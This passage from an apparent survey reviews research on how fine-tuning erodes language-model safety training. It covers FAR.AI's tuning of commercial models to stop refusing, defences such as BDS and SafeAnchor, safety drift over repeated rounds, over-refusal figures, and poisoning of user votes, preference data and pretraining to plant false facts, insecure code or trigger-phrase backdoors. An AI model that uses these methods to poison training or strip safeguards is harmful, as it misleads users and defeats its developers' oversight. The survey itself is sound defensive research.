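| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 | 92.4% |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 92.9% |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 93.0% |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 91.1% |
| BDS | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 93.8% |

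The defences fixed before fine-tuning (RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster) all performed much worse as the share of harmful data rose, while BDS's performance hardly changed. BDS also stayed below 2% with only 100 safety examples. With 10% harmful data, it scored 2.0% on school mathematics and 2.3% on general instructions, compared with 14.8% and 40.7% without a defence.

Even when all the customer's data was harmful, the score was only 1.8%. Reweighting can't fully explain this, because the shares always add up to 1 and there were no harmless examples to shift influence to. Much of the protection in that run probably came from the safety examples.

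The main test gave BDS an advantage. The safety examples, the harmful examples and the test prompts all came from versions of the BeaverTails dataset, so the provider had safe answers to the same kind of question the attack used. This is less worrying because Hu and colleagues also report scores of around 1% against harmful data from other sources and against identity-shifting examples. Harmless-looking examples chosen for the damage they do would be a harder test. If the answer in such an example is easy for the model to predict, the example has a low loss and BDS gives it more influence.

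### FAR.AI's tests of three companies' models

Commercial protections in early 2025 were much weaker than the protection BDS achieved in the laboratory. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by the research organisation FAR.AI on the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. FAR.AI also fine-tuned an open-weight DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters.

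The training sets for the three commercial models had 5,000 examples each. Harmful examples made up 2% of the data for GPT-4o and Claude, whose providers screened uploads, and 100% for Gemini, because Google did not block harmful data before training.

Before tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and Gemini had the highest StrongREJECT score, at 0.06. After tuning, all four models scored above 0.80 and rarely refused. The three companies' models ended up about as harmful as the open-weight model, despite the companies' control over training.

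The companies did not use all the control they had. According to Murphy and colleagues, a simple filter on the models' responses would have stopped these attacks, though not necessarily more sophisticated ones. A provider can impose such a filter because every response passes through its servers, whereas someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. The tests are therefore good evidence about the services as they stood in February 2025, but much weaker evidence about how well a provider could prevent attacks.

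One version of the DeepSeek model scored more than 0.93 even though it no longer reasoned and its answers had become much worse. The researchers discovered this by reading its responses, and instead reported a lower-scoring version whose answers they had checked.

### The services on offer in late 2026

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new users in May 2026 and, on 2 July, to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models based on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will stop working on 14 January, when OpenAI retires those base models. As of May 2026, Microsoft still offered reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview.

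Google is still expanding its service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. That model is a generation behind the Gemini 4 models Google released the same month. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can set the number of epochs, a multiplier on the recommended learning rate, and the adapter size, which determines how many parameters the training adjusts. They can also keep intermediate checkpoints and add an automatic evaluation. Customers choose what the evaluation measures, which is fluency in Google's example, so it does not ensure that tuned models are checked for safety.

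Customers can also train a tuned model again. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* suggests doing so to keep a model up to date with new data. A limit on the steps in one job would then do little to restrict total training unless the provider also counted the steps in all earlier jobs.

Google also offers reinforcement fine-tuning and, like OpenAI, lets the customer decide how to score answers. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the customer's reward function scores them, and Google's software uses the scores to update a LoRA adapter (Google Cloud, *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*). Google Cloud's *Quickstart* shows a reward function running at a web address that the customer supplies. The customer also sets the batch size and the number of answers per prompt.

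Amazon Bedrock offers a similar reinforcement fine-tuning service. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several supported models, including Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B. Customers score answers with their own code or another language model, and they can adjust the hyperparameters. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a maximum of 20,000 prompts.

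Reinforcement fine-tuning makes screening harder because the customer uploads prompts without model answers. A provider that looks only for harmful answers in the training data will find none. It would have to examine the reward function, the answers that earn high rewards during training, or the finished model.

Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives customers the most control over training. It launched in October 2025 with only open-weight models, the largest of which was Qwen-235B-A22B, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). The customer writes a training program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to Thinking Machines' servers. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* shows separate commands for computing the gradients for a batch of examples, using them to update a LoRA adapter, and saving the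 result. The customer's program controls which data to send, how often to update the adapter and when to stop. Customers can pick a standard loss or, according to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, write any differentiable one, meaning one from which the software can calculate gradients.

| Service | Training objective | Settings the customer controls | Who writes the training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
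| Google, supervised | Imitate the customer's examples | Epochs, learning-rate multiplier, adapter size | Google |
| Google, reinforcement | Customer's reward function | The same, plus batch size and answers per prompt | Google |
| Amazon, reinforcement | Customer's reward function | Optional hyperparameters | Amazon |
| Tinker | Any differentiable loss | Nearly all | Customer |

Thinking Machines promises customers "full control over the training loop", so Tinker is much closer to the open-weights setting than to the one in the survey. The company could still screen data or refuse to run a job, but to impose BDS, for example, it would have to take over a part of the program that customers now write themselves. Even strict rules would not stop a determined attacker, who could download the same open-weight model and train it elsewhere. The same applies to gpt-oss-20B on Amazon's service.

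### Releases with a protected part

A developer that publishes weights could try to keep some of a provider's control by protecting a small part of the model, as *Gradient Immunity* proposes. Its method adds a fixed layer after the last of the model's main layers. Let h be the row of numbers that represents a word at that point, and W a fixed matrix. The layer's output is

((hW)hᵀ)h

where hᵀ is h written as a column. When the training software works backwards through this layer, every term in its calculation contains either hW or the same product with W transposed. The developer picks W so that both products are close to zero for a set of harmful examples. The training signal from those examples then dies out at this layer and never reaches the ones before it. A second added component reverses the layer's effect on the model's output, so the model answers as it did before.

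The products are not exactly zero in practice, so the method blocks the signal whenever a related measure falls below a threshold that the developer sets before release. The attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning stayed close to its original level in all six combinations of model and dataset tested. However, the trade-off between blocking harmful examples and letting safe ones through was clearer with BeaverTails.

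This arrangement lies between an open release and a fine-tuning service, because the developer's gate stays in place if the protection holds. The attacker in these tests was weak, with about 100 harmful examples and a single processor. The provider of a fine-tuning service can keep the gate in place much more easily, because the weights never leave its machines.

### From a private model to a shared one

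A developer that keeps training its own model can use every defence available to a fine-tuning provider, some of them more easily. Repeating the safety training after each job is too expensive for a provider with thousands of customers, but a developer with one shared model has to do it only once per update. The developer can also discard any doubtful examples if it has millions, whereas a customer who uploaded 500 would notice if the provider removed some. If an update turns out badly, the developer can drop it and keep the old model running, since no customer is waiting for the result.

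The attack results are harder to apply to an outsider who contributes data to a shared model. In that job, FAR.AI's private models learned only from its own data, whereas an outsider's examples are mixed with everyone else's. The scores above 0.80 therefore don't indicate how much an outsider could change a shared model's behavior.

A small share of harmful data isn't necessarily safe, though. Hu and colleagues kept the harmful share at 10% and increased the customer's dataset from 500 to 2,000 examples. With Booster as the defence, unsafe responses rose from 3.8% to 33.6%. The number of harmful examples and the number of training steps both quadrupled, so the share alone did not determine the damage. If 0.1% of a million examples were harmful, there would be 1,000 harmful examples, five times as many as in the largest of those runs, although that model saw each example 20 times and a developer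 might use each one only once. None of the runs with BDS had a harmful share between zero and 5%, where most outsiders' datasets would probably fall.

BDS would need testing on mixed data. A sentiment dataset is uniform, so harmful questions and answers stand out. A developer's data covers thousands of subjects, and some harmless examples will have a high loss because they are difficult or come from a small group of users. BDS might reduce the influence of these examples as well as the harmful ones, and the model would then improve least for users it already served poorly.

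One version of the method looks suited to repeated updates. It uses a small neural network to predict an example's influence from its content, so the provider doesn't have to recalculate the shares for each new dataset. After learning from the sentiment data, the network assigned shares for a news-classification task it had not seen. With 10% harmful data, 2.8% of the tuned model's responses were unsafe, compared with 30.7% without a defence. This result covers only one transfer between two simple tasks, and the harmful examples came from the same source both times. A developer would face attackers who change their data after seeing which examples still work, as well as outsiders who write no examples and can only vote on the model's answers.

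## Repeated fine-tuning by a developer without an attacker

Almost all the experiments described so far ended after one round of fine-tuning. A developer that keeps training the same model starts each round from the previous round's weights, so small losses of safety can add up even if nobody intends harm. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured this by adapting Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn.

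### Five rounds on one model

In each round, the researchers used LoRA to train the model on 5,000 harmless examples for three epochs. They then calculated a safety score from 0 to 100 by averaging three results: how often the model refused harmful requests, how truthfully it answered questions that invite common errors, and how free its answers were from social bias.

The paper compares its own method, SafeAnchor, with several others. Plain LoRA has no safeguards against the loss of safety training. Interleaving is rehearsal with 10% safety examples in each round. SafeGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety training. The table gives average scores over five runs, with the points lost in each round in brackets.

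| After training on | Plain LoRA | Interleaving | SafeGrad | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 (13.1) | 82.5 (8.9) | 84.1 (7.3) | 89.8 (1.6) |
| Law | 61.5 (16.8) | 73.8 (8.7) | 76.2 (7.9) | 87.1 (2.7) |
| Programming | 43.6 (17.9) | 64.8 (9.0) | 67.4 (8.8) | 85.2 (1.9) |
| Finance | 32.7 (10.9) | 57.2 (7.6) | 60.5 (6.9) | 83.4 (1.8) |
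| Science | 24.9 (7.8) | 50.9 (6.3) | 54.3 (6.2) | 81.6 (1.8) |
| Average loss per round | 13.3 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

With plain LoRA, the second and third rounds did more damage than the first. Interleaving slowed the decline, but the model still lost 10% to 12% of its remaining score in every round. The order of the subjects made little difference. Across all six orders of the first three subjects, final scores were between 40.5 and 44.9 with plain LoRA and between 83.9 and 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Mistral-7B-Instruct declined similarly over three rounds, from 88.7 to 39.2 with plain LoRA and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor.

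A careful developer would probably lose less of the safety training than the plain LoRA column shows. Those runs used a learning rate of 0.0002, ten times the rate in the 2023 experiments with harmless data, and batches of only 16 examples.

The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. The three results average 24.9, so even if the model no longer refused anything, its scores for truthfulness and lack of bias would have to average about 37 out of 100, and it isn't obvious why training on law or finance would lower them that far. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller losses in the last two rounds to a floor in the refusal rate, but the score doesn't measure refusals alone. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than any single figure.

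### How SafeAnchor limits the loss

SafeAnchor looks for the few directions in which a change to the weights would most affect safe answers, and then keeps training from moving far along them. It starts with 500 safety examples, some pairing harmful requests with refusals and others pairing harmless requests with helpful answers. For each example, it computes the gradient g of the log-probability of the right answer with respect to the LoRA weights, written as a column of numbers. It then calculates

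F = the average of g gᵀ over the examples

This matrix, an estimate of the Fisher information, is large in directions where a small change in the weights strongly affects the safe answers. On average, about eight directions account for 90% of the total, although the LoRA add-on to a single weight matrix contains 131,072 numbers.

The second step changes the training itself. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the safety directions, and let g now be the gradient for the new subject. SafeAnchor replaces g with

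g − (1 − α) V Vᵀ g

where V Vᵀ g is the part of g that lies along the safety directions, and α is the share of that part to keep. If a gradient has a component of 0.30 along a safety direction and 0.40 along another, and α is 0.2, the components become 0.06 and 0.40. The method sets α lower in layers where F is larger. Removing the safety part completely gave a safety score of 79.6 after three rounds but lowered the average score on the three subjects from 62.7 to 58.3. The adjustable version did better on both, with 82.4 and 60.8.

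A penalty also discourages changes in the model's responses to the safety examples. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the current model with the model at the start of the round.

After each round, SafeAnchor tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the original, the model gets 200 more training steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current subject. This extra training took place after 3 of the 15 rounds in the main experiment and raised the score from 86.2 to 88.9 on average. SafeAnchor then recalculates the safety directions, because they shift as the model changes, and merges them with the old ones. Without this last step, the score after three rounds was 80.1 instead of 85.2.

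Most of the benefit came from restricting the updates. The penalty and the repairs together added 2.8 points. The full method took about 30% longer than plain LoRA and scored 1.3 points lower on the new subjects after three rounds.

SafeAnchor still lost about two points per round. One likely reason is that the penalty uses the previous round's model as its standard, so whatever the model loses in one round is missing from the standard for the next. The test after each round compares the model with the original, but it measures only refusals. Guo and colleagues give the repair threshold as 86.8, yet the average safety scores after the third, fourth and fifth rounds are all below that. Either truthfulness and bias got worse without triggering a repair, or the reported figures are inconsistent.

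If the score kept falling by two points per round, it would halve in about 23 rounds. That is a long extrapolation from five rounds, but a developer that updates a model often would need to restore safety periodically, because slowing the loss would not be enough.

### Rehearsal in other experiments

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) got much better results from rehearsal with a similar number of safety examples. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks were programming, summarizing German texts, and answering science questions.

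Without precautions, the ASR ended above its starting level in every task order. On average, it rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. But the erosion was less regular than in the SafeAnchor experiment. Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. Training on science questions raised Llama's ASR only to 10.4% when it came first, but the final ASR averaged 47.7% when it came last. In one order, Mistral's ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the final round. A developer therefore can't estimate the effect of a sequence by measuring each task's effect separately and adding them up.

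The researchers then added the same 500 safety examples to every round. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious, with helpful answers. The training loss was

L = L_task + β × L_replay + α × D

L_replay trains the model on the written answers, which is ordinary rehearsal. D is the average squared difference between the model's raw scores for each possible next word and the original model's scores. Reducing D is called distillation, and it teaches the model to keep responding as the original did. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions. The table shows averages over three of the six orders. Over-refusal is the share of 500 difficult but harmless requests that the model refused.

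| Method | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No precautions | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Rehearsal | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Rehearsal more than reversed the erosion, but it left Mistral refusing two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks did not reveal this problem, because they were similar for every method. Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior, which for Mistral included answering half of the harmful requests. It always used the original model as its standard, so small changes in one round could not become the baseline for the next. In two of the orders, a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced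 Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised its ASR by 1 to 6 points.

Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of SafeAnchor's advantage may also have come with more refusals of harmless requests. Their interleaving used about as many safety examples as this experiment did, yet it failed to stop the decline. The two studies scored safety differently, which may explain part of the gap, since rehearsing refusals does not necessarily protect truthfulness. The safety examples also came from different datasets, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only requests that the original model had already handled safely.

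Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared a wider range of methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They had a fine-tuning service in mind and tested only one task after safety training, so their results don't show accumulation. They trained the pre-trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then on 5,000 examples of school mathematics. These are the resulting ASRs:

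| Method | How it protects safety | Harmless data | 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | Distillation on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| A-GEM | Alters updates that would raise the loss on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 16.6% |
| Learning without forgetting | Keeps internal representations of the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 2.7% |
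| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalises changes to weights important for safety | 44.8% | Not tested |

DER used only 250 safety examples. With 50, or 1% of the amount of task data, its ASR on the partly harmful data was still only 3.5%. When 30% of the data was harmful, DER's ASR was 4.8%, whereas learning without forgetting already had an ASR of 55.6% at 20%. DER again led to over-refusal. With 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also solved slightly fewer mathematics problems. A developer would need to check whether so few safety examples are still enough over many rounds.

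### The amount and kind of data

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave a model safety training and then fine-tuned it on varying numbers of harmless examples, from 1,000 to 10,000. The model's harmfulness barely changed with the smallest numbers of examples, rose fastest over a middle range and then levelled off.

The plateau is not very reassuring, because after 10,000 examples the three models with the researchers' best safety training gave harmful answers to between 59% and 70% of requests. Harmfulness may have levelled off mainly because there was little safety left to lose. The experiment also compared single rounds of different lengths, all with data from Alpaca, so a series of rounds on different subjects might not level off at the same point.

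Zhang and colleagues attribute the forgetting partly to the stock wording of refusals. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with the same few words. A model can learn a stock phrase quickly because the phrase hardly depends on the request, but later training can overwrite it just as quickly. They therefore trained models to explain why a particular request was harmful and to suggest something safer. After further training on 10,000 harmless examples, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 35.1% to 60.6% with these explanations and from 41.9% to 79.8% with stock refusals. The explanations were also longer and more varied, so the experiment doesn't show which property helped.

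The amount of safety training lost also depends on the new data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that examples with large gradients, which change the weights most, did the most damage to safety. These were often questions with very short answers, such as a category label, where the model would normally have written more. Their method drops examples with an unusually high or low loss from each batch, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

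After fine-tuning on four tasks in sequence, Qwen3-4B had an ASR of 6.0% with this selection, 11.8% with a random fifth of each batch and 16.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Picking the examples with the smallest gradients lowered the ASR to 3.0% but reduced task performance by 1.8 points. The method needs no safety examples, and a developer with plenty of data could tolerate discarding most of it. However, examples with large gradients may include exactly what the developer wants the model to learn.

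### Later training that preserved safety

Two studies found little or no erosion, and neither used plain imitation of written answers for the later training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Safety meant avoiding risky actions. In one example, a user asked an agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but didn't specify the new dose. An unsafe agent guessed the dose and changed the record, while a safe one asked the user for it.

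Plaut used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses and penalises it for moving away from a reference model. Four models with 7 to 14 billion weights had all scored poorly on the safety test at first, despite their developers' safety training. Plaut trained them for safety and then for helpfulness. Let S be the safety score after safety training alone, H the score after helpfulness training alone, and SH the score after both in that order. The share of the safety gain that persisted is

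(SH − H) / (S − H)

For example, if S were 2.5, H were 1.5 and SH were 2.34, the share would be 84%. The actual average was also 84%, and individual results ranged from 64% to 105%. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model seems unlikely to explain this. Plaut points out that the same penalty had allowed large changes during the safety training, and the average was 84% at both penalty strengths tested. A test without any penalty would be more convincing. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap in this setting, so that helpfulness training would change a safety-trained model very little. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was simply weak.

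The other study concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, an Amazon study, analysed training that maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose the model has several ways r of approaching a request, with starting probabilities p(r), and g(r) is the chance that an approach leads to a correct answer. The best solution gives each approach a probability proportional to

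p(r) × exp(g(r) / β)

Training therefore favours approaches that succeed. If success and safety are statistically independent, this leaves average safety unchanged. Independence is plausible when the reward is for solving equations, but less plausible for an agent that can finish a task faster by ignoring a safety rule, since the reward would then favour unsafe approaches. Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss of safety that holds without assuming independence. The limit grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and beyond a certain distance it no longer rules out a complete loss of safety.

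In tests on five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. But the two supervised models came from other research groups and were trained on different data, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. Some of the reinforcement-learning models also started from base versions of Qwen, which had no safety training to lose. Reinforcement learning can also remove refusals, as it did when OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for unsafe answers.

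| Later training | Penalty for drifting | Later data | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, plain LoRA | None | Five subjects in turn | Large loss |
| Imitation with distillation | From the original model, on safety examples | Three tasks in turn | Little change |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | From the model before the round | Agent tasks, one round | 84% of the gain kept |
| Verifiable rewards | From the starting model | Mathematics or programming | Slight improvement |

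Training that preserved safety always included a penalty for drifting, but it usually changed the objective and the data too. Only the distillation experiment isolates the penalty's effect, because the researchers kept the tasks and rehearsal examples the same.

### How closely this resembles a frontier developer's training

These experiments are good evidence that drift can accumulate when a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model by imitation and takes no precautions. They don't show that a well-resourced developer couldn't contain it, since distillation kept two models near their starting point for three rounds with only 500 stored examples and a single processor.

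Most of the models had between 4 and 14 billion weights, and the largest had 32 billion. A frontier model might forget less because it has more capacity, but Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models had a stronger tendency to return to pre-training behaviour. The longest sequence had five rounds of roughly 940 updates each. A developer that updated its model every week would exceed five rounds in the second month, and one whose model learned from live users might do so sooner. Nobody has shown whether the methods that worked for three or five rounds would still work over fifty.

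The experiments also used very little rehearsal data by a large company's standards. More safety data would probably help, up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of safety data in the initial safety training from 10% to 80%, the models kept more of their safety through later training but became less useful. A developer has the resources to test many mixtures for a better balance, including mixtures with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

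None of the sequential studies repeated the full safety training after each round. SafeAnchor's 200-step repair comes closest, and it took about five minutes. A developer could also keep drift from carrying over between updates by starting each one from an earlier version of the model and training it on all the new data together with the safety data, though this takes more compute as the data grows.

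A release gate has to compare each version with a fixed standard. If it only required a new model to keep 95% of its predecessor's safety score, ten updates could reduce the score to about 60% of the original (0.95^10) without a single failure. Passing the gate is also weak evidence of how a model will respond to the next round of fine-tuning. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 0.06% of requests after safety training with DPO, but to 75.4% after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples. Vicuna-7B's rate rose from 7.6% to 48.5%, so a developer that chose Mistral-7B because it was safer before fine-tuning would have had the more harmful model afterwards.

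## Poisoned user feedback

When a developer trains on its users' ratings, outsiders supply part of the data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much a single user could change a model this way. The attacker only writes prompts and votes on the answers. This is very little control, even for the data-only setting, because the model writes the answers and the developer decides how to train on the votes.

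### Training on votes

Preference tuning is fine-tuning on judgements of which answers are good, instead of on examples to imitate. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict the judgements and then supplies the reward for training the language model. Two newer methods, KTO and DPO, train the language model directly on the judgements, without a reward model.

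Both compare the model in training with a frozen copy of it from before, called the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

r(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ]

where p is the probability that the current model gives this answer and p_ref is the probability under the reference model. At the start of training, r is 0. It becomes positive if the answer grows more probable and negative if it grows less so.

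KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, works with single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. It minimises the average of

1 − σ( f × β × [r(x, y) − z(x)] )

Here f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The term z(x) is the KL divergence between the two models on that prompt, so for an upvoted answer, only gains in probability beyond the model's general drift reduce the loss. A larger β again keeps the model closer to the reference, and Hillel and colleagues set it to 0.1. If there is no drift, an upvoted answer starts with a loss of 0.5, and making it 1,000 times more probable raises r to 6.9 and lowers the loss to 0.33.

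DPO, which Plaut used to train agents, needs a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same prompt. Its loss is the average of

−log σ( β × [r(x, w) − r(x, l)] )

The DPO loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one. If the rejected answer becomes 1,000 times less probable, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41 even though the preferred answer is no more probable than before. A model can therefore learn a preference from DPO without giving the preferred answer more often.

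### What one voter achieved

An attacker can't upvote an answer the model never gives, and gains little by upvoting one it always gives. Hillel and colleagues therefore used prompts that made the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one, and upvoted the false one. In a separate test, such prompts produced the false answer 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B, the open model used in the main experiments.

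The standard training set had 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The attacker aimed to teach the model invented facts about fictional animals, false financial news, and a coding habit that turns off a security check on internet connections.

To find out how much KTO could teach at all, the researchers first assumed an attacker with access to the training data, who could insert false claims as approved answers to direct questions. The model then picked the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. The ordinary user did less well:

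| Planted content | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animals | 5% → 51% or 65% | Back to its original answers |
| False news | 34% → 80.7% | Back to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% after the attack | 60% after the attack |

The higher figure for fictional animals comes from prompts that also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. Each multiple-choice question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. The results of 51% and 53% therefore show that the model did not clearly prefer the true or secure answer, but had not adopted the attacker's answer either.

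Attempts to teach the model false facts and false news failed on open questions with training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but few outsiders could supply half of a developer's feedback.

The open-question tests also better reflect the kind of model a developer would release. For the multiple-choice tests, the team trained the model for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0001. For the open questions, they trained it for three epochs at a fifth of that rate, partly to keep the model from collapsing. A developer whose users expect written answers would also have to use a low learning rate, and in that setting only the insecure code poisoning worked with the standard training set.

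The model's general ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of broad knowledge, it scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the attack with access to the data, and about 60% after the voting attack with fictional animals. It gained two points after the voting attack with false news. All of these models would have passed a release check that tested only general knowledge.

DPO was much less vulnerable than KTO. With the same data, the attack achieved only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open questions. Votes had some effect under both methods, but the numbers don't support the stronger claims by Hillel and colleagues that the effects were comparable and that the weakness does not depend on the loss.

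### Attackers who write both answers

Earlier attacks on preference data assumed that the attacker had much more access. In *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker wrote both answers in each poisoned preference pair and added the pairs to public datasets that developers might download. The attacker wanted to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of one dataset and just under 5% of another.

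The developer fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on the preferred answers and trained a reward model on the pairs. In each of three further rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, and the developer trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest. The attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers, which happened for 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. In ten of the twelve combinations with favourable sentiment, almost every answer contained the wanted mention. The reward model's accuracy on clean pairs did not fall, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would not have detected the attack.

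The attack depended on poison entering in two places. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that if the poison reached only the reward model, the attack would probably work only if the clean language model already produced the wanted mention in more than about 5% of answers. A voter faces much the same limit, because votes can only favour answers that the model gives. The threshold may be different for other models or behaviours.

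DPO is an unreliable way to poison a model, even for an attacker who writes both answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used training data in which 10% of the pairs had a preferred answer that was hostile to AI. After training, two models assigned the hostile answer the higher probability in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. Yet on new prompts about AI, only 30% of one model's answers and 7% of the other's were hostile. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO trains only on the difference between two answers. Success rates in their supervised fine-tuning experiments were between 82% and 100%.

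Better-chosen pairs can overcome much of this resistance. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about images, using the pairs expected to shift the model's preferences most. When the goal was to make models give misleading answers about how healthy foods are, poisoning 2% of the pairs led to success rates of 48.5% to 97%. Users who vote on responses can't choose the wording this way, so this result is more relevant to poisoning by contractors or through public datasets than through the thumbs-up button.

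### The number or the share of poisoned examples

Hillel and colleagues report that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In the false-news experiment, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect. When 10,000 ordinary examples diluted the poisoned ones to about 1% of the data, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoning. They attribute this to poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things and does not counteract them. This evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where the attack on news worked best.

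The broadest evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents to try to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

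They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests, but only when a trigger phrase followed the request. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. For n training examples, of which b are poisoned, the formula that they fitted to the results is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

According to this formula, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

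Suppose a developer's service has a billion interactions. The number an attacker would need depends enormously on which account is right:

| Assumption | Poisoned interactions needed |
|---|---|
| The share matters: 10%, as in the standard voting attack | 100 million |
| The share matters: 1%, as in the diluted false-news run | 10 million |
| The number matters: 200, as in the standard voting attack | 200 |
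| The Llama formula holds at this size | About 38 |

At 100 votes a day, one person would need two days to supply 200 votes and 274 years to supply 10 million. The last row extrapolates the formula to a dataset 10,000 times larger than any it was fitted to, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their results as well. The formula also describes an attacker who writes the harmful answers.

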